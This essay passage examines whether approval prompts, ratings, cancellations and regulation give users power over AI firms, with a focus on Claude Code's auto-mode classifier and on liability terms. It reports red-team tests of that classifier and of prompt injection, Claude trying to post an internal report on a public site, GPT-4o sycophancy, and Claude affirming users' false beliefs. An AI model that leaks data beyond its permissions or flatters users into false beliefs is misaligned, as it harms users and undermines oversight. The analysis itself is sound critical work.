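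OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends giving users so much authority on the grounds that, if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. This is a strong argument for letting people run their own lives, but it is weaker when the instruction affects someone else, because obeying the user is then also taking a side. The company also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

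Under Anthropic's constitution, when Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider whether the risk falls only on people who have agreed to it. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally respect the user's choice. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. This is close to the distinction in the piano case, because the other side has a claim not to be deceived but no claim to a good price.

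These rules make the model another check on the user, which may be useful when the user is careless or malicious. They don't give the people affected a veto, and most of the legal remedies come after the act. In California, someone whose confidential conversation was recorded illegally can claim $5,000 for each violation. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Both laws help only people who find out what happened. Amazon could study its own traffic and put up a block over a weekend, but a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered in a private chat may never learn that the altered image exists.

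## Whether user approval restrains the firm that deploys the AI

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder and its user refuses. Her refusal saves the folder but costs the company that supplies the agent almost nothing, because she has already paid for the month and the agent looks for another way to finish the job. The company loses money only if she gets so tired of refusing that she cancels.

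When iPhone users say no to Apple's tracking prompt, they withhold something advertising companies want. The company behind a coding agent seldom cares whether a user deletes a particular folder, so a veto protects the user from the agent's mistakes but gives them very little to bargain with. To restrain the company, users would need some influence over the decisions it makes for all of them.

### What the firm decides before it asks

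Many of these decisions appear in two of Anthropic's help pages. *Choose a permission mode* covers Claude Code, and *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the version of Claude that works in a user's browser.

| What the firm decides | Example | What a user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval | In manual mode, Claude Code reads project files without asking but asks before most edits and commands | Add rules that allow or block an action, or always require a prompt |
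| Which actions no approval can unlock | Claude in Chrome may not make purchases or permanently delete emails | Do it herself |
| What she sees when asked | The older Chrome side panel shows a plan, while the newer one asks about single actions | Ask questions before answering |
| How a session starts | Claude Code starts with automated review | Switch modes |
| Who answers for the result | The terms of use make the user responsible | Accept them or stop using the product |

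Anthropic's redesign of the Chrome side panel changed what users are asked to approve. In the older panel, a user who chose manual approval first saw a plan that listed the websites Claude would use. In the newer one, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action as it comes up. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, so if browser users behave similarly, the redesign removed the request they were most likely to reject. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but users could not refuse it through any approval prompt.

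### Automated review becomes the default

In March 2026 Claude Code still asked for approval before every shell command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. The company offered a preview of auto mode, in which its automated reviewer, the classifier, checks actions in the user's place. It made auto mode available to everyone in July, and on 14 August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans. By early December, anyone running a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode unless their settings specified another mode.

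Anthropic based its safety argument mainly on the experiment in which the classifier blocked most of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers approved most of them. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen, so it could not have tuned the classifier to catch them.

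Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. It ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only about one attack in a thousand succeeded against those models with no permission checks, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. Anthropic reports no comparison with manual approval for this test.

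Anthropic also describes actions that auto mode blocked when its own staff used it. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve things all day, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose instructions present it as a routine step in running a program's tests, though a tired user would probably miss it too.

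Anthropic had commercial reasons as well. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, started an agent at ten in the evening and found three sets of proposed code changes waiting in the morning. Business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more such changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Longer runs also use more of the service Anthropic sells. The company stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the computing the classifier uses, which removed one reason to switch it off.

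Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can set a default for their organisation or disable auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when changes to live systems could do serious harm.

These are real powers, but people have to know about them and care enough to use them. Vonk (2026), who had chosen auto mode for himself in June, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. That will probably be most people, judging by the visitors to the German shopping site who left the cookie boxes unchanged.

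Individual subscribers had one week's notice of the change. Anthropic let companies on enterprise plans keep the old default for longer so that their administrators could review the new one, and promised to notify them before switching. This is sensible for organisations with complicated systems. It is also what we would expect under the bargaining model, since an administrator who says no may be refusing on behalf of thousands of paid accounts.

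### A better check, or the firm's own

One can see the new default as replacing a weak check with a stronger one. Users were approving nearly everything, and many had turned the prompts off, so few lost a safeguard they were using. The classifier is stricter than they were in one respect, because auto mode sets aside the standing rules that some users had relied on to let Claude run almost any code. Auto mode also never approves sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

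But review has also moved from the user to the firm. Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, decides what counts as dangerous, and publishes the figures on how well the classifier works. For most accidents this hardly matters, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude to wipe a customer's database any more than the customer does. Their interests could diverge if an agent took an expensive route to a simple result, or chose Anthropic's own paid service over a rival's. A user who read the prompts might object, but the classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and neither of these would meet its criteria.

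On the evidence so far, the change has probably made agents safer for the typical user. It has taken away little of her power over Anthropic, because the old prompts gave her little. But she now knows less about what the agent does. Even a user who carelessly approves forty commands in an afternoon has some idea of what the agent is doing, and may notice that it is wasteful or keeps trying to read files it doesn't need. If she reads only the finished work, she has less to complain about, partly because she is less likely to notice such problems.

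Users' approvals also contributed to the change. Anthropic cited users' acceptance of nearly every prompt as a reason to stop asking them. That was a reasonable inference about the prompts, but a user who clicked "approve" to run a test did not know that her click would count towards a decision about who should review such requests in future.

### Who answers for an approved action

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what the company's agents do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

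Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly makes individual users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their instructions, and tells them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic limits what it owes a user to $100 or the user's fees from the previous six months, whichever is more. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, even if Claude destroyed a year's work. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees if their use of Claude leads someone else to make a claim against the company. The terms acknowledge that some countries' laws do not allow all of these limits.

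Those terms took effect before auto mode existed, and they fit it badly. A subscriber who leaves an agent running overnight can't confirm each action as it happens. She can check its code in the morning, but she can't recall an email it has already sent. Anthropic has taken over most of the reviewing under the new default, but the terms still leave the responsibility with her.

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examines accidents involving automated systems and argues that people often blame a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, summarises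 the idea.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while trying to fly it by hand. Much of the press coverage blamed them. They did make serious mistakes, but years of relying on the autopilot had given them little practice at taking over from it. A user who gets an approval prompt after three hundred harmless ones is in a similar position, though with much less at stake.

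Ben Green (2021) makes a related argument about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee algorithms. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice, they often override the algorithm when it is right, and explanations of how it works can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Green concludes that a rule requiring oversight may do harm, because it reassures the public about systems that nobody should be using and moves the blame from those who chose them to those who operate them.

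His clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not decided to buy the software.

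Green's evidence is about judges, police and welfare officials, who use algorithms to make decisions about other people. A software developer who oversees her own agent has more to lose from its mistakes than these officials do, and she can stop using it. But Green's argument about blame doesn't depend on the operator working for a government. A firm can advertise how much its agent does without supervision, then cite the clause that required supervision when the agent deletes the wrong files.

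Firms can reasonably reply that people ordinarily answer for what they authorise others to do. An owner who tells a dealer to sell a painting has to honour the sale, and an employer usually has to pay for damage her employees do in the course of their work. The user of an AI agent chooses the task, decides what the agent can reach and keeps the benefit. If she bore none of the loss, she would have less reason to keep backups or to withhold her customers' records from the agent. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks each action himself when Claude is working on live systems.

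That reply explains why users should answer to the people their agents harm, but not why the firm should owe the user so little. The terms of use give the user most of a principal's burdens but few of the rights that usually come with them. In agency law, the agent owes duties to the principal too, so a dealer who carelessly sells a painting for a tenth of its value has to compensate the owner. Ratification also requires the principal to know the material facts, and a user who has approved one line of script often does not.

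A better rule would generally place losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, as Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A user who gives an agent access to her only copy of a database can avoid losing it most cheaply, by making a backup. But if the classifier passes a command it should have flagged as destructive, Anthropic can correct the fault once for everybody, whereas each user would have to read thousands of commands to guard against it. A firm that had to pay for such failures would have a financial reason to reduce them, whether or not users noticed them.

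### Ratings as a signal to the firm

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings can influence how a company trains its next model, so rating an answer may change the company's product more than approving or rejecting an AI's action does.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and agreeing with almost anything they said, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly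 off.

So users' ratings contributed to a fault that users then complained about in public. A person who clicks thumbs-up is saying only that she liked that answer, and people like praise. She may still object to a product that praises everyone, once she sees what it has told other people.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for a similar problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer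 than one conversation in a thousand.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's words or judgements, often with regret. Some users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them later told it "it wasn't me".

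People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may want to be told what to do, which they are entitled to want. Even so, the pattern weakens the case that ratings will restrain a firm. Users can't mark Claude down for giving them a false belief that they still hold. And if a company trains a model to win approval, that approval is poor evidence that the model is good, for much the same reason that subjects' belief in a ruling party doesn't justify the party if it taught them that belief.

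Companies need not follow the ratings blindly. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means this part of the training did little to correct the problem.

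Users of Claude can opt out of having their conversations used to train Anthropic's models, but the company's consumer terms still allow it to use conversations they have rated. A user who wants to complain about an answer to a private question by rating it must therefore let the company use that conversation.

### Leaving

A user who objects to what a company does can cancel her subscription, which costs the company money in a way that refusing a prompt does not. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel, at first because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group that supports Donald Trump. The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic had already refused to drop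 its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. By early March the campaign's organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only pledged to leave or shared the message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every participant had left, it would have lost about one in six hundred of them.

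Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. The campaign seems to have been part of the pressure, along with objections from some of OpenAI's own employees, who are harder to replace than subscribers. Users could not have had the same effect by refusing approval prompts, however many they refused.

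The boycott worked as well as it did partly because leaving was easy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch in a few minutes, and Anthropic offered a tool for importing what ChatGPT had remembered about its users. A subscriber who cancels Claude gets no refund but keeps access until the end of the paid period. Leaving is much harder for a company such as Garner Health, which Vorwerck describes. Garner gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, connected it to its customer records and other main systems, and built its software development around auto mode. Garner would be a bigger loss to Anthropic than any single subscriber, but it would also lose more by leaving.

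Leaving also helps a user only if another company offers better terms. A user who dislikes being responsible for everything an agent does will find similar terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex has an automated review mode too. She is like the worker whose possible employers all search bags at the end of a shift. If she cancels, the company sees only that she left, and it may not learn which decision she objected to unless campaigners tell it.

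Under Anthropic's consumer terms, anyone who keeps using Claude after the company posts new terms has accepted them, and anyone who doesn't accept them must stop using it. Locke similarly argued that a traveller tacitly consents to a country's laws by using its highways. Inferring consent is less absurd for Claude, because giving up a chatbot is far easier than emigrating, but many users will never have seen the new terms.

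### Checks from outside

The European Union's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from the firms. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign their oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

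The Act also requires designers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Green cites research in which this tendency persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check, so awareness may not be enough. Most coding agents and personal assistants fall outside the high-risk category, unless someone uses them for a purpose on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications. The oversight duties therefore leave Claude Code's default settings largely to Anthropic.

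Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the decision in writing, with evidence that any human review it relied on worked. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green does not propose this for private firms, but if it applied to them, Anthropic would have had to submit its comparison of testers with the classifier to somebody who could reject it. Anthropic published the comparison, which is more than most companies do when they change a default, but it did not need outside approval.

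Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that a constitution normally limits those who hold power and has different people write, enforce and interpret the laws. Anthropic does all three for Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it when it likes. The two also point out that users are bound in practice by the terms of service, which Anthropic can amend as well. In August 2025, for instance, it began using consumers' conversations for training unless they opted out, and extended how long it could keep the data from 30 days to five years. Anthropic has also acknowledged that models it supplies to the American military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

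Anthropic could answer that it uses the word "constitution" for what constitutes Claude, its basic character, and never offered the document as a charter for users. That answers the complaint about the name. The document still has some value as a check, since outsiders can only accuse a company of breaking a standard they know about, and Klaassen and Schroeder credit Anthropic with stating its intentions more clearly than many rivals. But a user who catches Claude breaking the standard has no procedure for making the company do anything about it.

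In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel proposes giving users the right to clear rules, to an explanation when a decision affects them, and to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals. She also proposes an independent body to oversee Anthropic. Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, notes that Meta must respond publicly to each of the Board's recommendations within 30 days, and that Anthropic has described no equivalent process.

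Meta can still reject a recommendation, and Nossel concedes that the Board's powers are sharply limited. The Board's approach would also be difficult to apply to AI agents. The Board can decide whether a disputed post should stay up, but an agent may take thousands of actions for one user in a night, and people will appeal few of them. A board for AI agents would do more good if it could review the choices a firm makes once for everyone, such as a default or a liability clause, and delay them until the firm had answered the board's objections.
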